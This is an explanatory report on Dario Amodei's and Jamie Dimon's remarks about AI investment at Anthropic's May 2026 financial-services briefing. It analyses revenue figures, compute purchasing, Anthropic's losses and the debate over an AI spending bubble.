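# Dario Amodei and Jamie Dimon on AI investment at Anthropic's May 2026 financial-services briefing

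## The event of 5 May 2026 and its background

On 5 May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, and Jamie Dimon, the chairman and chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, appeared on stage together for the first time. The event, "The Briefing: Financial Services", was held in New York, where Anthropic presented its products to banks and insurers. Investors disagreed at the time over whether AI data centres would ever earn back the money invested in them. Dimon, whose bank buys AI, said that the technology was worth a trillion-dollar investment, and Amodei said that demand for the models Anthropic sells had far exceeded its forecasts.

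Anthropic invited an audience to Lower Manhattan and streamed the programme, scheduled for 11:00 to 12:30, to everyone else. It addressed the event page, *The Briefing*, to the executives who decide how financial institutions use AI, such as chief information officers and heads of innovation. On the page, the company said that the old question of whether AI could meet the industry's demands for precision, compliance and oversight "has been answered". This was a sales event, and JPMorgan was already a customer. In *Anthropic's "The Briefing: Financial Services" Event Was Different in the Best Way*, an analysis for the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, Tauschek and Lang found Amodei and Dimon milder about the dangers of AI than they had been with other audiences.

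Andrew Ross Sorkin, a CNBC presenter and New York Times journalist, interviewed Amodei and Dimon. Early on he asked whether the alarm over AI-enabled cyberattacks was warranted. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber 'freakout' is warranted* that the question drew a pause, a laugh from the audience and no direct answer. They also discussed the regulation of AI models, Anthropic's growth, jobs, and the future of today's software companies. Amodei said some of those companies might do better than ever and others might go bankrupt.

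The newsletter AI4FIs, which covers AI for credit unions, described the rest of the program. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, presented work by three customers: the insurer Allianz, the bank BNY and the credit-rating company Moody's. Nicholas Lin, who runs Anthropic's financial products, then demonstrated ten new agent templates. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a multi-step task using tools, with limited human direction. Each template is a ready-made set of instructions, data connections and helper agents for one kind of financial task.

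Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, followed with a talk on productivity. He projected that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth over the next decade. That would roughly double the recent rate, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time*. McCrory drew on Anthropic's own index of how people use its models, so both the data and the forecast came from the company that sells the models. For the closing panel, Anthropic brought on Lori Beer and Marco Argenti, the chief information officers of JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, and Peter Zaffino, the chief executive of the insurer AIG.

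### The two companies

Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former researchers from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic. The San Francisco company develops the Claude family of AI models and sells them mainly to businesses. It launched a version of Claude for finance in July 2025 and promoted it with a streamed event, Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2025). Less than a year later, financial institutions made up 40% of its fifty largest customers, and finance was its second-largest source of business revenue after technology, according to a Reuters report that the Singapore broadcaster CNA published on the day of the briefing. Amodei was best known to the public for his warnings about AI, and he had spent much of 2025 predicting that it could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI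 white-collar bloodbath* that he softened this forecast on stage.

JPMorgan Chase is the largest bank in the United States, and Dimon has led it since 2006. He told the audience that the bank first used AI in 2012 and now applies it in areas including risk, fraud, marketing, design and note-taking. His endorsement was valuable to Anthropic partly because few people in finance command as much attention. The two men spoke again later in the year in a filmed conversation for the roadshow (presentations to prospective investors) before Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to *Anthropic IPO roadshow*, an online directory's page on Dimon's interviews.

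### How the money moves

Training and running AI models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Much of it is in data centres owned by the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and rent out data centres on the largest scale, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their spending on buildings, chips and power equipment is capital expenditure, or capex, which buys assets that last for years, unlike spending on wages or electricity. They pay at the start and earn the money back, if at all, over the working life of the assets.

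Anthropic obtains compute from Amazon, Google and others, runs Claude on it, and charges businesses, including JPMorgan, to use the model. Part of what a bank pays Anthropic goes on to a hyperscaler, which must cover its capital expenditure from such revenue. Neither Dimon nor Amodei ran one of the companies that build most of the AI infrastructure. Dimon could speak with authority about AI's value to a bank, and Amodei about demand for Anthropic's models, but whether the total investment is recovered depends on many other buyers whom neither man sees.

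AI companies prefer two measures of growth to ordinary annual revenue. The first, run-rate revenue, scales a recent short period's revenue up to a full year. A company that takes in $2.5 billion in a single month has a run-rate of $30 billion, even if it earned far less than that over the previous twelve months. The second, annualised growth, is how much a company would grow in a year if one quarter's growth rate were repeated for four quarters. The eighty-fold growth that Amodei announced at the briefing is annualised, so it does not mean that Anthropic's revenue multiplied by eighty in three months.

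### Spring 2026

The large technology companies had just reported their first-quarter results and another round of heavy spending on AI. Dimon later said on JPMorgan's second-quarter earnings call, in remarks carried by the brokerage site Webull, that AI investment had risen from $400 billion in 2025 to $700 billion in 2026. He said forecasters, including the bank's own, expected a little over $1 trillion in 2027. He put total capital expenditure at about $4 trillion. On those figures, AI would account for roughly a quarter of the total in 2027.

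Spending on this scale worried investors because the revenue had to come later, from customers who were still working out what they wanted AI for. According to the website The State of AI, JPMorgan's research department spent months defending the investment against talk of a bubble, and projected that the hyperscalers' capex alone would pass $1.1 trillion in 2027 while their operating cash flow kept pace. Holders of software shares worried instead about competition from Anthropic. Reuters reported that those shares had been falling for months because investors expected Anthropic's products to replace what the software companies sell.

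Banks had a more immediate reason to pay attention to Anthropic. On 7 April the company had released a model called Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, because it could find and exploit flaws in software. The trade publication Banking Dive reported that on the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the big banks to an emergency meeting about the model, and that Dimon could not attend. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. The Trump administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for every lawful purpose.

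None of this had slowed Anthropic's business on Wall Street. Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) described the company as the dominant AI provider there, with OpenAI releasing competing tools for finance. Axios also noted that Anthropic was likely to go public in the autumn, so the growth figures Amodei gave to bankers, and any praise from Dimon, the head of the largest American bank, would also interest future shareholders.

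### What the two men said about spending

Anthropic's event page has a link for watching the sessions but no transcript, and AI4FIs directs its readers to a video of the whole event. The written record consists of accounts by journalists and analysts, whose wording sometimes differs. Dimon told the audience that he had spent part of the weekend with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had built a research dashboard in twenty minutes. In Lichtenberg's version of the quotation, he wanted to know about asset swaps, the spread between buying and selling prices for Treasury bonds, and "quitting the markets". AI4FIs instead has "market liquidity", which is almost certainly what a banker would have asked about. The slip is harmless, but it shows that published quotations from this event may not be exact.

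The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita gave a much broader account, in which both men's message was that AI is so powerful that any sum invested in its development is justified, provided that it brings a real business return. This is a reporter's summary, and the newspaper did not present it as a quotation from either of them. The article is also imprecise elsewhere. It says Anthropic's revenue rose eighty-fold in the first quarter, leaving out the word "annualised", and then reports that yearly revenue went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, which is a little more than a tripling. Reuters kept the qualification, as did Howley (2026) in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon Isn't Sure How Consumer AI Will Play Out*, a report for Yahoo Finance.

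Both halves of the Polish summary have counterparts in Dimon's recorded remarks. Tauschek and Lang quote him as saying that the technology is so powerful that it is "worth the trillion-dollar investment". The part about returns resembles a remark Howley recorded, "If it makes you better off, you make the investment". Dimon was talking there about businesses buying AI, not about the AI industry as a whole. He had just said that he could not tell how the consumer market would turn out, since a free product such as Google's Gemini may be all that many people need. He then said that a business looks at AI as it looks at any investment and asks what it gets for its money, whether it is buying hardware, software or machine learning, or hiring salespeople.

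He was describing how a company decides on a purchase. Rzeczpospolita applies that test to the whole industry's spending on AI development, which removes most of the claim's content, because any investment is justified if it pays off. In May 2026, investors wanted to know whether the spending on AI would pay off.

According to a Fox caption on a video of Dimon, he advises Wall Street not to worry about whether AI revenue keeps pace with the trillion-dollar buildout, because the technology will pay for itself, though not in a straight line. This forecast comes closer to an answer than the Polish summary, which gives only a condition. But the caption is also a paraphrase, and Fox gave no date or occasion for it, so it cannot settle what Dimon said at the briefing.

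None of these reports, however, quotes Amodei endorsing the industry's total spending. The remarks they quote from him about money concern Anthropic's growth and its surprise at that growth, and include his comment that "the cone is even wider than I thought". The cone is his image for the range of revenues Anthropic might have by the time the compute it orders today is ready for use. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* explains that data centres take one to two years to build, so Anthropic has to decide how much compute to buy long before it knows how much it can sell. A wider cone means that the company could sell far more than it planned for, but also that it knows less about its own future. Amodei spoke of "absolute radical uncertainty" in the same remark.

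Even Rzeczpospolita, further down in the same article, names only Dimon as a supporter of trillion-dollar spending. Tauschek and Lang do the same, although they add their own inference that Anthropic's growth settles who will pay for all the capital spending. Amodei may have said more on stage than reporters wrote down, but they would hardly have left out an endorsement of trillion-dollar spending from the head of a leading AI company.

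Amodei had addressed the industry's spending directly five months earlier, in December 2025, when Sorkin interviewed him at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. His view then was much less comfortable than the one Rzeczpospolita attributed to him. According to the summary of the podcast episode, DealBook Summit's *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble 'Concerns'*, he said that the enormous sums could backfire and that Anthropic risked spending too much as well as too little.

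## Dimon's case: AI spending should be judged like any other business investment

Dimon was more confident than Amodei about the industry's total spending. According to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report, he said that the roughly $1 trillion going into data centres would probably make sense over time, and that "technology tends to pay for itself, just not in a straight line". The same remark appears in Fox's undated caption. Asia Business Daily's *JPMorgan and BlackRock CEOs Dismiss 'AI Bubble' Claims*, which draws on Bloomberg and Axios, places it at Anthropic's event, so he almost certainly made it on stage on 5 May. In that account, he added that there would be winners and losers, and that some people would say "I told you so".

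The argument is strongest when it starts with the buyers. A company buys AI because it expects to be better off, and it stops paying if the product disappoints. Business customers have their own profits at stake and other uses for the money, so revenue from them is good evidence that AI is useful. AI has uses in almost every department of a large company, so many more purchases should follow. Because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, revenue will lag behind construction for a while, and a few bad years would not prove that the construction was a mistake.

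All this assumes that buyers can tell whether they are better off, and in October 2025 Dimon himself was unsure. At a Fortune conference, he distinguished generative AI, which writes text and code, from older kinds of AI, which his bank had used successfully for specific jobs such as catching fraud. Some people said generative AI saved them hours, but he asked what those hours were worth if nobody knew how they were spent. "We don't really know," he said (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Jamie Dimon gets real on AI*). He also thought it was a mistake to calculate every efficiency too carefully.

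A company may also buy AI to keep up with its rivals. Tecotzky and Alexander (2026), in *Jamie Dimon says JPMorgan has to invest in AI*, report that Dimon defended the bank's technology budget on its January earnings call. He said JPMorgan had to invest or risk falling behind, and that its rivals included financial-technology companies as well as other big banks. A bank in that position has to compare its profits with what it would earn if only its rivals had AI, so buying can be the right decision even if profits never rise.

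### From one buyer to the whole industry

Every purchase can pass Dimon's test while the AI industry loses money. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for an AI system that saves it $3 million. The bank is $2 million better off and should buy. But if the AI company and the data-centre owner together spend $1.5 million a year to supply the system, including buildings and chips, they lose $500,000 between them. The bank looks only at the price, which can stay below the cost of supply for as long as investors cover the difference. Society still gains in this example, because $1.5 million of spending produces $3 million of savings.

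AI can therefore be good for society and for the customers who use it without being good for the investors who pay for the data centres. Dimon has been clearest about the benefit to customers. On JPMorgan's earnings call of 14 July 2026, transcribed in Benzinga's *JPMorgan Chase Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026), an analyst asked whether AI would eventually let the bank's costs grow more slowly. Dimon replied that no company benefits uniquely from AI, because its competitors use it too, and that "the ultimate beneficiary of AI will be our customers". If banks could keep such gains, he said, computerisation would already have raised their margins to 80%. He later added that smaller competitors would get AI through suppliers such as Fiserv and FIS. The bank in the example would not keep its $2 million for long, because competition would pass most of it on to depositors and borrowers.

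The same reasoning applies to the companies that sell AI. If several of them offer models of similar quality, they too will have to pass their gains on to customers, including JPMorgan. Dimon seems to expect this. In a CNBC interview in July, he said that companies could see the cost of AI rising and would be rational about it, "like any other resource we use". They would send their queries to the cheapest token, according to EconDash's *Jamie Dimon says businesses are already getting smarter about AI spending*. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, by which AI companies charge.) He added that JPMorgan negotiates with its vendors "all the time". Such careful buying is what his investment test calls for, but the more companies do it, the harder it becomes for sellers to recover what they have spent.

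Sellers do have some protection. Lichtenberg noted in his report on the briefing that business contracts can run for several years at high margins, and that a customer who has built a product deep into its operations finds it expensive to leave. Sellers can also keep prices up while computing power is scarce. Larry Fink, the chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, said on the day of the briefing that there was no AI bubble, and that the bigger problem was demand growing faster than expected. But the shortage may ease once the industry has built everything Dimon expects it to build.

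### The internet comparison

Dimon relies on history to argue from the buyers' gains to a return on the whole investment. Asked about an AI bubble in a Bloomberg interview in London on 7 October 2025, he recalled the internet bubble. He said he could name a hundred companies that had been worth $50 billion and then disappeared, but that Facebook, YouTube and Google came out of the same boom. *Jamie Dimon warns leaders not to ‘put their head in the sand’* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI would work even though "not everyone invested is going to have a great investment return". He told the BBC that month that AI would pay off in total, "but most people involved won't do well", according to City AM's *JP Morgan warns on AI bubble amid Bank of England caution*. At the Fortune conference a week after the London interview, he said that AI as a whole was not a bubble, though parts of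 it might be, and that "in total, it'll probably pay off".

His phrase "in total" is ambiguous. He may mean that the profits of a few big winners will exceed everyone else's losses. An investor who owned a piece of everything would then do well even if most of the investments failed. Or he may mean that society will get more from AI than it costs, whoever ends up with the gains.

The history of the internet is much better evidence for the gain to society. Facebook started in 2004 and YouTube in 2005, after internet shares crashed in 2000, so people who held those shares at the time of the crash owned no part of either company. Both companies did benefit from cables and users that earlier investors had paid for, so a bust can leave something useful behind. In Quartz's *Is the AI boom actually a bubble?*, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos calls the AI boom "a kind of industrial bubble" and says explicitly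 that society benefits from the inventions afterward.

The AI boom is also larger than the one Dimon compares it with. finanzen.ch's *Aktien von Meta, Amazon & Co* (2026) reports figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that compare both booms with the size of the US economy. Forecasters expect the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to run at about 3% of US GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. Spending on telecoms and fibre-optic cable peaked at 1.2% in 2000 and then collapsed. Housing investment reached 6.6% in 2005, but AI spending is building up almost twice as fast as housing did at its fastest. A larger investment needs larger winners to repay it, and no one can infer from Google's later profits whether the winners from AI will be large enough.

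Dimon's phrase "not in a straight line" also puts no limit on how long the returns might take. An investor who wants 10% a year on $1 trillion needs about $1.6 trillion back after five years, or about $2.6 trillion after ten. A technology that only breaks even after ten years is therefore a poor investment, even if it is useful.

JPMorgan's lending reflects the cautious side of Dimon's view. Jeremy Barnum, the bank's chief financial officer, said on the July call that it had turned down some data-centre loans. He said the main things to ask about in such deals were power supply and tenants. Lenders have a particular reason to be choosy because they lose money on failures and earn only interest on successes, so lending to a future Google would not make up for the loans that failed. In November 2026, Benzinga's *AI Risk Is 'Moving Somewhere Harder to See'* reported that JPMorgan and Citigroup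 were looking to offload AI debt as investors grew wary.

### Business and consumer AI

Dimon applied his investment test only to businesses and left open how the consumer market, with its free products, would turn out. The distinction is reasonable. A company can compare the price of AI with the money it saves or the sales it adds. Someone planning a holiday with a chatbot gets convenience. They may value that highly, but the product can still earn little because they have little reason to pay when a competitor offers something similar for free.

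Companies can also make money from a free product by selling advertisements. Howley reports that Google took in $77.25 billion from advertising in the first quarter of 2026, so it can easily afford to give Gemini away. OpenAI, which began much later, reached a run-rate of $100 million a year within six weeks of starting its trial of advertisements in ChatGPT. That was a fast start, but the revenue is still tiny compared with Google's.

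OpenAI is the obvious test of Dimon's doubts about consumers. Howley described consumer products as its main source of revenue, although Lichtenberg wrote on the same day that business customers had become the mainstay of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* cited Wall Street Journal reporting that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, which implies spending of about $21 billion.

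These figures fit Dimon's doubts, but they are weak evidence for them. Two flat months is a short period after a year in which revenue almost tripled. The totals also don't separate consumers from businesses, so growth may have stalled because businesses moved to a competitor. And the loss includes spending on future models, which may earn that money back. Stronger evidence would be consumer revenue levelling off while business revenue kept growing at the same company. The loss does show that a company can have a very popular product and fast-growing sales while its investors still pay for a large part of what customers use.

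The two markets are also less distinct than Dimon suggested. On the July call, Barnum said that bank employees who use AI to summarise analysts' long reports do not need the latest and most expensive model. He said the bank should use "the right model for the right purpose", including open-source models where appropriate. Dimon had said much the same about consumers and Gemini. A business will pay for AI that makes it better off, but for many tasks a cheap model will do that as well as an expensive one.

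### Before and after the briefing

Dimon praised AI and worried about share prices both before and after he appeared with Amodei. At the Fortune conference in October 2025 he said that some asset prices were "in some form of bubble territory", and he had just told the BBC that he saw a 30% chance of a stock-market correction. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 he said his anxiety about the next downturn was high and that high asset prices added to the risk. In a Bloomberg interview in the week of 21 May, about two weeks after the briefing, he warned of "too much exuberance" in the markets. *Jamie Dimon sees ‘exuberance’ in markets* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects the remark to the high valuations of AI companies and of the technology giants building data centres.

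The warnings are compatible with what Dimon said at Anthropic's briefing. A data centre can earn a good return on its construction cost while people who paid too much for its owner's shares lose money. But for anyone deciding whether to invest, the price matters as much as the return. In the published accounts of the briefing, he mentions winners and losers but not the prices investors were paying.

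Dimon did become more positive about what AI can do. In October 2025 he could not say what the saved hours were worth, but in July 2026 he told analysts that he fully expected "huge efficiency" in certain parts of the bank. At the Economic Club of Chicago on 14 October 2026, he said that AI was doing things nobody would have imagined five weeks earlier. He predicted that in thirty years people might work three and a half or four days a week and have an income of $300,000 each, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon predicts shorter workweeks, higher incomes*. Society could benefit on this very large scale without today's investors getting their money back.

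It is less clear how much spending he was defending. In May he had praised a "trillion-dollar investment". By the yearly figures he gave in July, the industry would spend about that much in 2025 and 2026 combined, and then the same amount every year from 2027. (Benzinga's transcript includes those figures in an answer by Barnum, but AllMind's *Q2 2026 JPMorgan Chase & Co Earnings Call* (2026) attributes them to Dimon.) In undated remarks in TelecomTalk, he put the whole build-out at $5 trillion and again concluded that it would eventually pay off. He took that figure from a report that he thought was JPMorgan's and had not yet read. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the bank's midyear outlook gave a similar total, $5.5 trillion, and called the boom profitable for now.

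Dimon thus reached the same conclusion about $1 trillion as about $5 trillion, which is inconsistent with his own test. A company that would hire a salesperson for $100,000 might be foolish to pay $500,000 for the same one, and Dimon does not say in any of these remarks how much AI spending would be too much.

His figures also vary. In Mumbai on 21 September he told CNBC-TV18 that spending across the hyperscalers' ecosystem had been about $300 billion in 2025, compared with the $400 billion he gave for AI in July. Slok's estimate for 2025 was 1.4% of US GDP, or a little over $400 billion, so the July figure is probably better. Dimon also said in Mumbai that the investment was adding about one percentage point a year to American growth. But GDP includes the money spent on building a data centre even if the data centre never earns it back. Some of the money might otherwise have gone into other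 projects, and Dimon said in July that other capital expenditure might fall a little as AI spending rises.

By late 2026, other parts of JPMorgan were more specific about who would have to pay until revenue caught up. Its private bank told clients in an outlook that the boom would continue only if investors financed the gap between infrastructure spending and consistent revenue, according to Spear's' *J.P. Morgan*. JPMorgan Asset Management said that hyperscalers were borrowing more because their AI spending had outgrown their cash flow, and that higher interest rates were making the debt more expensive, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan Says AI Boom Is Driving A ‘Rare’ Profit Cycle* (2026). The free cash flow of the five largest American hyperscalers, the cash left after capital expenditure, had turned negative. According to finanzen.net's *Neue Phase des KI-Booms voraus?*, forecasters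 thought it could stay negative until at least 2028. In the spring, JPMorgan's research department had still expected cash flow to keep pace with the spending.

Grace Peters, a strategist at the private bank, was more hopeful. According to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan’s Grace Peters Sees AI Handling 40% Of US Tasks By 2040* (2026), she thought 2027 could be the low point for the hyperscalers' free cash flow and wanted to buy their shares, though she said investors now demanded evidence of returns. The asset-management arm recommended European shares instead, arguing that the gains from a technological revolution eventually move from the companies that build it to those that use it, and that Europe has more of the users. The argument came from marketing material, but it follows from Dimon's remark that the benefits of AI go to the customer.

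## Amodei's case: demand has beaten forecasts, but buying too much computing power can bankrupt a company

Amodei has to order computing power in advance, whereas Dimon looked at AI spending as a customer. Amodei said that Anthropic had projected tenfold growth and instead saw annualised growth of about eighty-fold in one quarter. This was good news for the company, but when he said "the cone is even wider than I thought", he was also admitting that its forecasts had been a poor guide to how much computing power to buy.

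He repeated the figure the next day at Anthropic's developer conference in San Francisco. In a quotation published by CEOInterviews as *Dario Amodei on company growth*, he says the company had planned for anything from a little growth to tenfold growth. Tenfold was probably well above what it thought most likely. Fortune (2026) reported that he blamed the surge for the company's "difficulties with compute" and called it "just crazy" and "too hard to handle". Anthropic even went to a rival, Elon Musk, for more capacity. The deal costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on ninety days' notice, according to the prospectus of Musk's company SpaceX, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

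### What eighty-fold growth means

Revenue that triples every quarter is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as large after a year, so Amodei's figure of 80 amounts to saying that Anthropic's revenue had roughly tripled in three months.

Anthropic's published run-rate revenue grew a little faster than that. In an announcement quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, the company put it at more than $30 billion in early April, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. That is 3.33-fold growth, or about 123-fold annualised. The gap looks large only because annualising takes the fourth power, which magnifies small differences. Starting from $10 billion, the figure Amodei used for the beginning of the year, the same $30 billion gives 81-fold. The dates also matter, because at a threefold quarterly pace $9 billion becomes about $27 billion on 31 March and reaches $30 billion about nine days later. Amodei was also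 speaking of "revenue and usage" together, and the two need not grow at the same rate. The figures agree about as well as rounded numbers can, but they are only precise enough to support "about threefold in a quarter".

Revenue in Anthropic's accounts rose more slowly. The company published its quarterly results in the autumn, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures for the second and third quarters, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives first-quarter revenue. The growth rates come from Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish report that draws on CNBC. The annualised rates and the first-quarter operating loss are calculated from the published figures.

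| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Growth, annualised | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | 132% | 29-fold | $1.7 billion loss |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | 35-fold | $1.0 billion profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.7-fold | $0.6 billion loss |

When growth speeds up sharply, as it did early in 2026, run-rate revenue shows it immediately, but much of the increase appears in the accounts only in the following quarter. The eighty-fold figure fairly described how fast the business was growing in those months. But no quarter's revenue has grown at that rate, and by the summer the pace had fallen below fivefold.

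Amodei's longer-term growth figures are easier to confirm. In December 2025 he said that revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, reaching between $8 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025. His figures were run-rates, and actual revenue was about half as large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. Actual revenue still grew at close to the tenfold rate he claimed, by a little over ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025.

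### The bankruptcy argument

In February 2026, Amodei explained why forecasting errors worry him so much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why he did not buy all the compute he could get, given that he expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon it would earn money. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. But because of the long wait for data centres, he already had to decide how much compute Anthropic would have in 2027.

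Amodei gave an example that began with annualised revenue of $10 billion at the start of 2026. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted this trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, and would owe $5 trillion. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $50 billion and then $250 billion, leaving the company $750 billion short in the first year alone. If the tenfold growth came a year late, the company would have $100 billion to pay a $1 trillion bill. Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt him, and that "no hedge on earth" could prevent it.

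In the transcript, $10 billion is the annualised revenue at the start of 2026. Fortune's article on the interview describes 2026 as "tracking around $10 billion", which a reader could take for the whole year's revenue. That reading would move the date for reaching $1 trillion to the end of 2028.

The $800 billion case is more extreme than it needs to be. The imagined company goes bankrupt only because it spends everything it expects to earn on compute. A company that planned to earn $1.50 for each dollar of compute would order about $667 billion a year, and could still pay for it if revenue came in at $800 billion. It could not survive on $250 billion, so the argument holds for errors of the size Amodei worries about most. He is probably right about hedging too. A company with too much compute would normally rent some of it out, but if demand for AI disappointed, its competitors would also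 have spare capacity.

Patel did not think this was consistent with Amodei's beliefs. He argued that a company with a country of geniuses could use them for its own research even if JPMorgan did not want to hire them, and that a rival that bought $1 trillion of compute would get ahead of one that bought $300 billion. He suggested that Amodei was acting as if trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. Amodei agreed that buying more would bring some gain, but said the rival might go bankrupt first. He also predicted that the industry would reach trillions in revenue before 2030.

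Amodei has the stronger argument here. A company that buys too little computing power loses sales and some ground in research, but it can order more the next year, while buying far too much can bankrupt it. He had described his expectation of one to two years as "more like a 50/50 thing", so a company that staked everything on that timeline would be risking bankruptcy at roughly even odds. Someone can refuse that bet and still believe that the technology will probably arrive soon.

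### Rivals, business customers and margins

Amodei thought some competitors were buying too much computing power. In December 2025 he said that there were "some players who are YOLOing", slang for gambling recklessly because "you only live once". He would not name them, although Sources took him to mean OpenAI. In February he told Patel that some companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet", and were doing things because they sounded cool. He offered no evidence for this, and he had an interest in making a competitor look reckless. His rule for Anthropic was to buy an amount it could afford "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning one where nine out of ten possible outcomes would be better.

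He gave two reasons why Anthropic could withstand overestimating demand. Its customers are mainly businesses, whose spending he called less fickle than consumers', and it has better margins. He illustrated the effect of margins with a simplified model of an AI company that spends $100 billion a year on computing power. Half of that computing power runs models for customers and brings in $150 billion, while the other half trains new models and brings in nothing yet, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is a third lower than expected, revenue falls to $100 billion and the company breaks even, with more computing power left over for research.

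In this model, a company that predicts demand correctly makes money as long as its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is above 50%. It loses money if it overestimates demand. If it underestimates demand, it earns more, but customers use the compute it wanted for research. Amodei therefore thought an AI company could swing between profit and loss from year to year, rather than follow the usual start-up path of losing money for years and then turning profitable for good.

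It is uncertain whether Anthropic's own gross margin exceeds 50%. Before the company published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) used compute data to estimate a second-quarter margin of about 44%. A company with that margin that used half its compute for training would lose money even if it forecast demand perfectly. Anthropic made an operating profit that quarter, so either the estimate was too low or training used less than half of its compute.

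Amodei also expected margins to last. Dimon thought competition would pass the gains from AI on to customers, but Amodei said prices would not fall all the way to cost because there were only about three leading companies and their models differed. He referred to the Cournot model, in which a few sellers each decide how much to produce and the price settles above cost. In the textbook case with three identical sellers, the markup is a quarter of the gap between cost and the most any customer would pay. The Cournot model suits an industry where companies choose their capacity years ahead. It fits less well if customers can switch to cheap open-source models for much of their work, as JPMorgan's finance chief said his bank should do where appropriate.

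The prospectus supports part of what Amodei said about business customers. In the first half of 2026, 74% of revenue came from customers spending at least $100,000 a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. But Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, found that five unnamed customers provided about a quarter of revenue, and that many customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time. Customers who can increase their spending ninefold in a year can presumably also reduce it quickly. Unless they have signed long contracts, having businesses as customers protects Anthropic less than Amodei suggested.

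Some of the revenue may also not last, because it may come from distillation, in which other developers use Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice but did not disclose how much revenue it brings in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

### Losses and the price of buying too little

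Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed them, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss although no money leaves the company. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, is a much better guide to the business, and was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over the same nine months. In 2025 Anthropic lost $8.1 billion, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement, on revenue of $4.6 billion.

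The third quarter is the most informative, because Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million back to a loss of $567 million while sales were still rising. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than compute ordered years ahead. Asianet Newsable puts total compute and infrastructure costs at $10 billion for the quarter, so about half went on short-term capacity. If that short-term capacity had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have made a small operating profit.

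In Amodei's model, a company loses money only if it has bought too much compute, and a company that has bought too little takes compute away from research. Anthropic made this loss partly because it had bought too little and rented more at a high price. Underestimating demand therefore costs more than the model implies, although still far less than bankruptcy.

The expensive compute also helps to explain why growth slowed. Understanding AI's analyst, who read the original prospectus in full, called the slowdown the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances and thought demand for its products might be nearing saturation. A shortage of compute seems a likelier cause, because a company that is running out of customers has little reason to pay extra for more capacity unless it wants that capacity mainly for training.

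October's figures are also evidence that demand has not saturated. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*, Ghaffary and Forgash (2026) report run-rate revenue of $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, so one good month can raise it considerably. Two more months at October's percentage growth rate would take it to about $105 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the $100 billion in Amodei's February example of tenfold growth. In December 2025, Amodei did not know whether 2026 would bring $20 billion or $50 billion.

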